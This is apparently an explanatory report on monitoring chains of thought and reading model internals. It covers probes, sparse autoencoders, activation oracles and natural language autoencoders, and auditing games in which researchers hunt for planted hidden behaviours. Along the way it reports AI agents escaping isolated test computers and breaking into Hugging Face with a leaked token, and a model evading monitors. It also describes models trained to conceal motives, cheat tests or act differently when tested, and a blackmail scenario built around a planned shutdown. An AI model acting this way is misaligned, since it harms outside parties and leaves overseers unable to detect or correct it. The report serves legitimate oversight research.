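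The model's deference to experts may be spread over many components, or the methods may have been too weak to find it. Either way, the monitor's perfect score is no evidence that anyone understands the behaviour, and it does not show that the reasoning is faithful. The chains of thought mentioned the expert in 73% of the cases Li and colleagues examined, but mentioning the expert does not prove that the text describes how the cue worked.

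They conclude that evidence for faithfulness and evidence for monitorability cannot substitute for each other. They want researchers who make claims about chains of thought to list each link between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict, and mark it as supported, unsupported or assumed. The studies show why a developer should test a monitor on the misbehaviour it is supposed to catch, but each involves a small number of cases, and they do not show that faithfulness and monitorability are unrelated.

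### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had asked them to solve difficult security exercises on isolated computers. The agents escaped these computers, exchanged messages through an internal software service and looked for answers on other companies' systems. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed.

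The chains of thought contained plenty of evidence of the misconduct. One agent wrote that the group was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token" and that this was "arguably unauthorized". Others called the activity clearly unethical and declined to join. Long, difficult misconduct like this should appear in the written reasoning, according to Korbak and colleagues' argument.

OpenAI already had systems that monitored chains of thought, but it was not running them on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began on 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the agents' activity came on 19 July. By that account, monitoring would have alerted the team about nine days sooner.

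That estimate may be optimistic. During the investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitor better at recognising this type of behaviour. A monitor without that change might have caught less.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records that a security tool flagged unusual network activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents that were using the internal service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. Since the incident, OpenAI has required monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

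### GPT-6 Astra reveals less

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a week after its report on the intrusion. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In March, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

The company had a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra did, such as whether a hint had influenced it or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The monitor saw only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. When it saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and some were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when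 the reasoning was longer.

The gap did not close everywhere. On a set of health questions testing the influence of a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained an apparently independent justification. The cue experiments are designed to detect this kind of undisclosed reason. Yet Astra's final answers to the same questions cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, the opposite of the usual pattern in Young's data. A monitor that saw only actions and outputs generally did better on Astra than on its predecessor, though not always because Astra was more open. When the monitor had access to everything, it generally did worse on Astra than on its predecessor.

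Astra can also do far more without written reasoning. OpenAI mentions tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that models may now be able to complete tasks about ten times as long this way. This weakens the main premise of Korbak and colleagues' argument. Models may no longer need to write out their working for tasks that once required it, and misconduct within the new limit might leave no written trace. Astra also has more control than earlier models over what its chain of thought contains, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when the company instructed it to.

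In September OpenAI was still investigating why the model's control had increased along with its ability to work without written reasoning. It was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the model by grading the reasoning text, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not explain the increase in control. Davies and Bearman note press reports that Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which can pass activations through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token. Such a design would let a model complete more steps without writing them down, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports.

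The disclosure led to an unusually public argument between people who had written the 2025 position paper together. TNW (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra was that the model behaves better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is relevant evidence, but the drop is harder to interpret when the model's reasoning reveals less, because some misbehaviour may have gone undetected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. The company is investigating several, including monitoring activations, and says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit unless it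 has new ways to show that a model is aligned.

### Five conditions for useful monitoring

Davies and Bearman list five conditions that chain-of-thought monitoring depends on and propose something for developers to report about each. They reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026.

| Condition | How it can fail | What developers should report | What they report now |
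|---|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | The model does the work in its activations | Access to raw reasoning and architecture details for qualified outsiders | Limited access, under agreed terms |
| People can read it | It drifts into compressed or unnatural language | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | All three report on legibility; Google DeepMind uses the proposed score |
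| It is faithful | It justifies an answer after the fact, or the words do not reflect the work they support | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test | Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests, but no company reports a full set |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or the reasoning misleads it | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | All three report results, but from different tests |
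| Reading the reasoning improves on watching actions alone | The reasoning is too poor to help, or monitoring of actions catches up | Results with actions only, reasoning only and both | All three report comparisons, with different methods |

The conditions help locate a problem. The cue experiments concern faithfulness, while Li and colleagues' jury failed the fourth condition, which is to catch the fault. Their other monitor may fail the fifth, because the final answer alone was enough to classify every case. Astra can work without written reasoning, which puts the first condition at risk. If that condition fails, the others are largely irrelevant.

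Davies and Bearman are too strict in writing that readable reasoning is useful only if it reflects the model's actual computation. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion left incriminating text that would have been useful to a monitor even if it was an incomplete account of their computation. Li and colleagues recount a supporting argument by Scott Emmons and colleagues, who distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that the model needs to compute it, and hold that monitorability matters more than faithfulness for catching misbehaviour as it happens. Partly faithful reasoning can be enough to raise an alarm, but it would not be enough to tell a claimant that she now knows every reason her claim was refused.

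Other developers have reported difficulties. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still found the model's reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about its Mythos models. Davies and Bearman hope that regular disclosure would damage a company's reputation when monitorability declines, and reassure each company that its rivals are also making sacrifices to preserve it. But they concede that OpenAI published its findings about Astra, attracted heavy criticism and released the model anyway.

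Most of the published figures also come from the developers' own private tests. Davies and Bearman want outsiders to repeat their review with deeper access, for example through evaluators who work inside the companies. Several developers set some precedent in early 2026 by giving the evaluation group METR raw chains of thought for a pilot assessment. An office that receives only summaries of the reasoning cannot make these checks itself. Li and colleagues point out that a summary may leave out the hesitation and self-correction that would have shown a monitor how far to trust the answer.

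## What can be read from a model's internals, and how is the reading tested?

If a model's written reasoning leaves out what drove its answer, the missing factor may still show in its activations. But the activations at each token are thousands of unlabelled numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them that the benefits model has detected an old appeal. Researchers have several methods for interpreting these numbers. The narrowest produces a score for one question that the researcher chose in advance, while the most ambitious produces several paragraphs of English. The English is easier to understand than a score, but it contains many more claims that could be false.

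### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. To test whether the benefits model registers old appeals, they could collect 2,000 files, half of which contain a note about one, run the model on each file and record the activations *h* at one layer. They then look for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make this score high for files with a note and low for the rest:

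score = w · h + b

The dot stands for multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding up the results. Researchers then test the probe on files they did not use to find the weights.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used probes to test whether the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, held information about the words it had read. Probes for the presence of particular words scored 0.77 to 0.80 on the ordinary model, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the activations contained some of this information.

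Probes take very little compute to run, so a developer can apply them to every token a model produces. But someone has to think of what to look for and supply labelled examples. A probe for old appeals would not reveal that the model also responds to foreign surnames.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who don't know what to look for could try to label the model's individual units, or neurons, but one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata recalls a famous example in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts spreads each concept over many of them.

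A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes an activation *h*, rewrites it as a long list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to reduce the loss. The first term of the loss is the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises feature activity. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. In the benefits office example, an SAE might turn 4,000 numbers into 50 active features out of a possible 100,000. Training does not specify what the features should mean, so researchers look up the passages on which a feature is most active and label it, such as "missing document".

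In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe an SAE reading of a model that researchers had deliberately given dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate in recipes. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive behind the habits, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that graded the model's answers.

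### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show which ones affected the output. An *attribution graph* traces this for one prompt and one output word. Researchers estimate how much each active feature raised or lowered the score of the word, directly or through other features. For a direct link, the calculation is roughly:

contribution = activity of the feature × change in the word's score per unit of activity

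A feature with an activity of 3 that raises the score by 0.4 per unit contributes 1.2 to the score. The researchers drop the weak links and draw the rest as a diagram from the words of the prompt to the output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to study an odd answer by Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The graph contained an "ends in 92" feature at the tool's output and an "ends in 91" feature from an answer the model had worked out while reading the question. Both features influenced the final answer, but the "ends in 91" feature had a stronger effect.

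### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input, along with a question in ordinary English. In Anthropic's version, the oracle usually starts as a copy of the model under study. The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the software adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own at those positions. Researchers train the oracle on questions whose answers they know, such as whether a text is positive or which words came just before the point where they recorded the activation.

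In one test, the model under study had learned to play Taboo, a game in which it gives clues to a secret word but never states it. The researchers took activations from the start of the model's turn and asked the oracle for the secret word. The oracle could often name it, even though it had never been trained on activations from the Taboo-playing version of the model.

An oracle can answer many questions that would each need a separate probe, but its answers may include inferences that the model did not make. Anthropic gives the example of a model whose internals encode several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine the clues itself and report that the model represents the user as Irish.

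### Natural language autoencoders

With a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), nobody has to ask a question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns one activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone:

activation h → text → rebuilt activation ĥ

Training rewards the verbaliser for text that lets the reconstructor get close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as a fraction of variance explained:

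fraction explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing h̄, and 1 means it is perfect. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Text can get a good score without being readable. In early experiments, some NLAs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now start by training both copies on summaries that Claude writes of what a model might be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. This keeps the output readable, but they acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases.

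In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, and that line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The model then ended the second line with "rabbit", so it appeared to have planned the rhyme.

### Present but not used

Finding information in a model's activations does not prove that the model used it to produce the output. Barez and colleagues recount an early dispute of this kind. When transformers appeared, many researchers visualized which words a model attended to, and others questioned whether attention was enough to explain what the model did.

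In the case of the rigged tool, for example, a researcher who looked only for the tool's result could have found 492 in the activations and concluded that the model relied on the tool, although the model answered 491.

The same mistake is easy to make in the benefits office. The model has to write the claimant's surname in the letter, so its activations encode the surname whether or not the surname affects the recommendation. A probe that detects foreign surnames with 99% accuracy would therefore not be evidence of bias.

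### Ruling out simpler explanations

A good score can also reflect what a probe has learned rather than what the model represents. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. Suppose a probe identifies nouns and verbs with 97% accuracy. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and retrains the probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. If it scores 92% on them, its 97% on nouns and verbs is weak evidence of how the model represents grammar. The original result would be much more convincing if the probe scored 60% on the random labels.

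Researchers also check whether they could have learned the same thing from the text alone. In Li and colleagues' study of security flaws, the probes looked impressive, but a classifier that saw only the text did about as well. Activation oracles have the same weakness. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle can infer the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text alone, a problem known as *text inversion*. The paper's remedy is to train oracles on questions about what a model will write next in its chain of thought, using only activations from the earlier part.

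*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a control for text inversion. Three copies of a model each concealed a different word. The system's formatting and the user's message were identical for all three, so the word could not be inferred from them. At those positions, the verbaliser still named the word that copy was concealing 12% to 25% of the time, so at least some of what it wrote must have come from the activations.

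### Changing the activations

The most direct way to test a reading is to intervene on the model's internals and check whether the output changes as the reading predicts. Researchers can *ablate* a component by removing its contribution, *patch* it by replacing its activations with those from another run, or *steer* the model by adding or subtracting a pattern of activations.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a good example. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-option questions with perfect accuracy. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to a single feature associated with refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. When they turned that feature down, accuracy rose to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss:

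(93 − 48.1) / (100 − 48.1) ≈ 0.87

The result is convincing because untargeted damage to the model would have left it guessing, at about 50%. Interventions that worsen a model's performance are harder to interpret, since removing almost anything might do that. Researchers therefore compare them with random changes of the same size. Anthropic presents this work as preliminary.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their reading of the rhyme by editing the NLA's text. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and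 some completions were odd.

Adding a pattern for "mouse" might also have made the word more likely without changing any plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number but included hidden instructions under which even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, and the resulting change in the activations made odd answers much more common. Random changes had less effect. Because the edit named no number, it more likely altered what the model represented about the reward. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

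A reading can be correct even if an intervention based on it fails. When the researchers completely replaced Opus 4.6's activation at the line break, the rhyme did not change. The same operation worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at a different layer. Opus's plan for the rhyme may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

### Predicting something new

A reading is also more credible if it predicts something the researchers did not already know. For example, they can label an SAE feature using one set of passages, then test whether the label predicts where the feature is active in another set.

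An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. In one conversation, the NLA's text referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that the training data contained questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language, then searched for such data and found it. This is strong evidence because the data existed independently of the NLA and the search could have shown the guess to be wrong.

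Tests of prediction also need a baseline. NLA explanations got better at predicting facts about a model and its input over training, although on one classification test the gain was only from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model that simply read the whole input would probably do well on all of these tests. The results therefore don't show that these tasks require an NLA.

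### Readings that contain false claims

NLA explanations often describe things that are not in the text. The explanation of the rabbit couplet, for example, quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that readers can easily catch these errors by checking the text, but that false claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch.

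The details an NLA invents are usually related to the passage's subject. For example, on a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were right more often than other claims. They advise reading NLA text for its themes and confirming anything important by another method.

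Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the scoring method is flawed. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but a wrong description can do that too. Similarly, a witness who remembers "the man in the blue coat" may lead the police to the right person even if the coat was green.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested this distinction on one publicly released natural language autoencoder (NLA). The judge was the NLA's own reconstructor, which should favour the NLA because, unlike a human reader, the reconstructor can compare a description with the real activation. It ranked the true description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the rival description was the same except for one false claim, it ranked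 the true one higher only 60.2% of the time. That result is compatible with chance, given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points.

Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from an NLA for the model Qwen-2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction, though the true share is probably higher because the test is insensitive. Rewording the explanations did little harm, but removing their main content words ruined the reconstruction. The reconstruction score therefore seems to depend on whether an explanation gets the gist right.

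For a benefits office, the details matter most. "The claimant appealed and won" and "the claimant appealed and lost" have the same gist but differ in one claim. An NLA might reliably show that the model was representing a dispute over benefits but be a poor guide to which outcome it was representing.

The evidence conflicts on whether more training leads to more false or unsupported claims in explanations of activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in NLAs for Claude models stayed roughly constant. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased with training for Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. They limited the increase by training explanations to distinguish between ranges of possible activations instead of rebuilding a single one. The two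 teams used different models and measures, so both results may be right.

The two halves of an NLA could also develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that only the reconstructor can decode. Dingeto produced such codes in all five standard runs on small artificial tasks. Neither Denamganaï nor Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found much sign of them in full-sized NLAs, where paraphrasing the text made little difference.

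Activation oracles also give made-up answers. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the oracles' free-form answers were right 22% of the time on one Gemma model and 43% on a larger one. Some wrong answers repeated a word from the question, such as "secret". The probability an oracle assigned to its answer was a good indicator of correctness for the larger model but a weak one for the smaller.

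### What the readings leave out

All of these methods capture only part of what a model computes. An NLA that explains 70% of the variance leaves 30% unexplained, and that could be the part that matters. The results also depend on the layer. In the model with the chocolate habit, an NLA near the middle layer mentioned the motive behind the habits, while NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive.

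Different SAE training runs can produce different features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and found that the SAEs shared only about 30% of their features. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the main failures of SAEs, along with features that never activate and duplicate features. If "missing document" appears as a feature in one run but not the next, an auditor should hesitate to call it part of the model.

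Probes can also stop working when the model changes. Dingeto found that probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the information they were trained to read was still in the activations. A simple correction that needed no new labels restored them in all nine cases tested. A benefits office that monitored its model with a probe would have to check the probe again after every update.

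Long outputs are a practical obstacle. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that understanding one attribution graph took a person a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so explaining a 3,000-token chain of thought for a single claimant would take 1.5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Sampling a few tokens can miss the important passage, and in one of their tests it missed suspicions that were explicit in the model's reasoning.

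### Complete understanding or useful tools?

For years the most ambitious researchers hoped to explain a whole network by breaking it into understandable parts and showing how they interact. Barez and colleagues treat this as one of six directions in the field in their November 2026 survey, which examines whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They find it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss, and they warn that partial or mistaken understanding can create false confidence.

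In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI, instead of making complete understanding of models its main goal. They measure progress on *proxy tasks*, which are experiments with measurable results that stand in for the real problem. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the chain of thought, and develop new tools only when those fail. Their leading example is an Anthropic audit in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour until researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

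Proxy tasks make it harder for researchers to mistake an appealing explanation for a finding, because they expose methods that add nothing to a simple baseline. They also favour research whose use is obvious in advance. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely begin with an obvious use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world.

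Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) says that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misbehaviour that models do not mention and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. One reason is that reading a model's outputs and reasoning may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported a similar change in GPT-6 Astra. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

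Other researchers have become more optimistic about full understanding. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. In the image model that first discouraged researchers, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, they could interpret 99–100% of them. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most neurons even in very large language models, but calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds, researchers could study a model's neurons directly instead of using SAEs, whose features vary between runs.

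In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text without training a classifier. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons also worked about as well as trained methods did. Neurons are therefore useful, but researchers who labelled every neuron would still have to explain how they work together.

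How much of a model someone needs to understand depends on what they want to establish. A benefits office needs only a partial reading of its model and a good causal test to find out whether old appeals affect the model's recommendations. It would need an account with no important gaps to establish that the model would not misbehave under any condition, and none of these methods can yet provide one.

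## Do internal readings find misbehaviour that questioning misses?

The benefits office tried its model on 300 made-up applications, but that test could not detect a model that handles real files differently. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) states a theorem that two models can behave identically in every test an evaluator runs and still act differently elsewhere. To tell such models apart, an evaluator needs evidence beyond test results. A model's internals are the obvious candidate, and researchers have begun to test whether they help in practice.

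### Models that pass the same tests

An evaluator sees only a finite set of conversations. In each one, the model's next action depends on the conversation so far and on any cues about whether this is a test. For a given set of cues, the probability of a whole conversation is a product over its turns:

P(conversation) = product of [P(evaluator's message) × P(model's action, given the conversation and the cues)]

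Only the second factor depends on the model. If two models have the same action probabilities in every conversation the test can produce, each possible set of results is as likely from one as from the other, so no method of scoring the results can tell them apart.

The theorem assumes that two such models exist, so it is not evidence that any particular model behaves this way. Santos-Grueiro illustrates the idea with an agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half of the bridges have them in real use. An agent that takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise would pass every test. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. Ordinary training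 on examples was enough to produce this difference.

A second result limits how far behaviour in tests and in real use can differ:

gap in behaviour ≤ √(2 × information in the cues)

Suppose half of a model's conversations are tests, and cues in them would let the model guess correctly 55% of the time whether it is being tested. Those cues carry about 0.005 nats of information, so the model can misbehave at most about 10 percentage points more often in real use than in tests. If the cues allow 90% accuracy, the limit rises to 86 points. Evaluators can therefore narrow the gap between test and real behaviour without examining the model's internals, by making tests harder to recognise. But making tests harder to recognise does little about rare triggers. A condition that occurs in one real case in 10,000 and never in a test hardly helps a model recognise tests, yet the model could still misbehave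 every time it occurs.

In principle, a model's internals are enough to determine whether it would misbehave, because the weights determine what it would do with any input. But someone has to interpret them. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust good behaviour rather than a superficial rule that happens to hold during tests.

### A planted motive

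Auditing games test whether investigators can do this. Researchers plant a behaviour in a model, and investigators who do not know what it is try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of the model from that game, the variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the chocolate habit. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Some of the preferences were harmless, such as chocolate in recipes, but one was an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal this. To win, investigators had to discover that the model's motive was to exploit known flaws in the scoring.

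Four teams of people took part. The three that had the model's weights and training data found its objective, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

The successful teams also had the data, so that result does not show that the weights made the difference. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks activations into features, if its training data included the invented documents, but they failed with an SAE trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first SAE worked largely as an elaborate search engine for incriminating documents.

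They therefore built a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in English, without training it on those documents. Anthropic reports that an AI auditor using the NLA found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, even without access to the training data. Without the NLA, the auditor found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is some of the clearest evidence that internal readings can reveal something that questioning misses, because the researchers had trained the model to hide its motive from anyone who asked.

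The auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. If a developer ran it ten times, with each attempt independent and 13% likely to succeed, there would be a 75% chance of getting at least one correct report, but no simple way to tell which report was right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rules so that reports could earn more credit for evidence from internals, which the earlier rules had undervalued. They checked the new rules by hand on 22 reports. The change seems reasonable, but it favours the tool they were testing.

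The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found. It mainly helped the auditor connect a habit it had already elicited, such as the chocolate, to the motive behind it. When the auditor could search only the early training data, it often typed in "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, so the NLA added nothing. Developers can run that search but outside auditors rarely can, and there may be no document that explains real misbehaviour.

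### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing a tool on one motive in one model gives only limited evidence of how well it works. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or making up citations about AI safety. They made four versions of each behaviour by teaching it with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, then using one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The stronger method also penalised confessions directly.

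The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The most successful tool was black-box and raised this to 58.0%. It gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, which can draw out things the model conceals when it answers as an assistant. A helper model writes varied openings, and the agent reads all the continuations. Two other techniques that used a helper model reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper, none of the three did better than chat.

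The white-box tools did worse than these, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | White-box tools on average, compared with chat alone | Text completion with a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9% against 40.2% | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | About the same | Modest gain |
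| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better than chat |

On the models in the last row, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone. Those models confessed least, so they may most resemble a capable model that conceals its behaviour well. If so, neither route currently helps much with overseeing such a model.

Some white-box tools did help with particular behaviours. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat, 8 with an SAE and 14 with activation oracles, which answer questions about activations. These results are for the version that learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Two black-box tools reached 15 on the same version. Another group of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers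 and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped with this group, but a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation did. With that tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions, because the invented users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic.

### Why a good clue may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal evidence of the planted behaviour and still not help the agent identify it. Often the agent didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the attempts where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it. When it could force the model to begin an answer with particular words, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

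Some tools also made the agent less successful. One white-box tool adds a pattern of activations meant to make the model more honest. Models altered this way often confessed to misconduct that nobody had planted. The agent spent its time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. A black-box tool hurt the agent's performance in a similar way on some models. It supplied summaries of ready-made test conversations, and agents that read them questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone.

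Relevant evidence helps only if it leads the investigator to the right idea. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to the cheating. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and did not try a task with tests the model could cheat on. This behaviour is easy to check for once someone suspects it, but a feature about programming contests could mean thousands of other things.

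These results may improve with better investigators, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late 2026 standards. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the support built around a tool, such as a helper model that writes the prompts, mattered as much as the tool itself. They suggest that this may change as agents become more capable. Black-box tools don't always do better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

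The 58% also does not show that ordinary users can find misbehaviour by questioning a chatbot, because the agent had advantages that a person with one output lacks. It could rewrite the model's instructions, run large batches of prompts and compare the replies, and it knew there was something to find. An Anthropic researcher who got warm feedback from the biased model would have no reason to suspect it, and other users would never encounter the bias. A benefits claimant likewise has only one letter and cannot run the model on anyone else's file. Auditing games compare two kinds of professional investigation, so they show very little about how well contesting individual outputs works.

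### Does Claude recognise a test?

Researchers auditing a model before release don't know the right answer in advance, as they do in a planted-behaviour game. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to look for signs that the model knew it was being tested. In one test, the model learns that an engineer will shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, the model declined to blackmail him and expressed no suspicion in its reasoning, but the NLA's text described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

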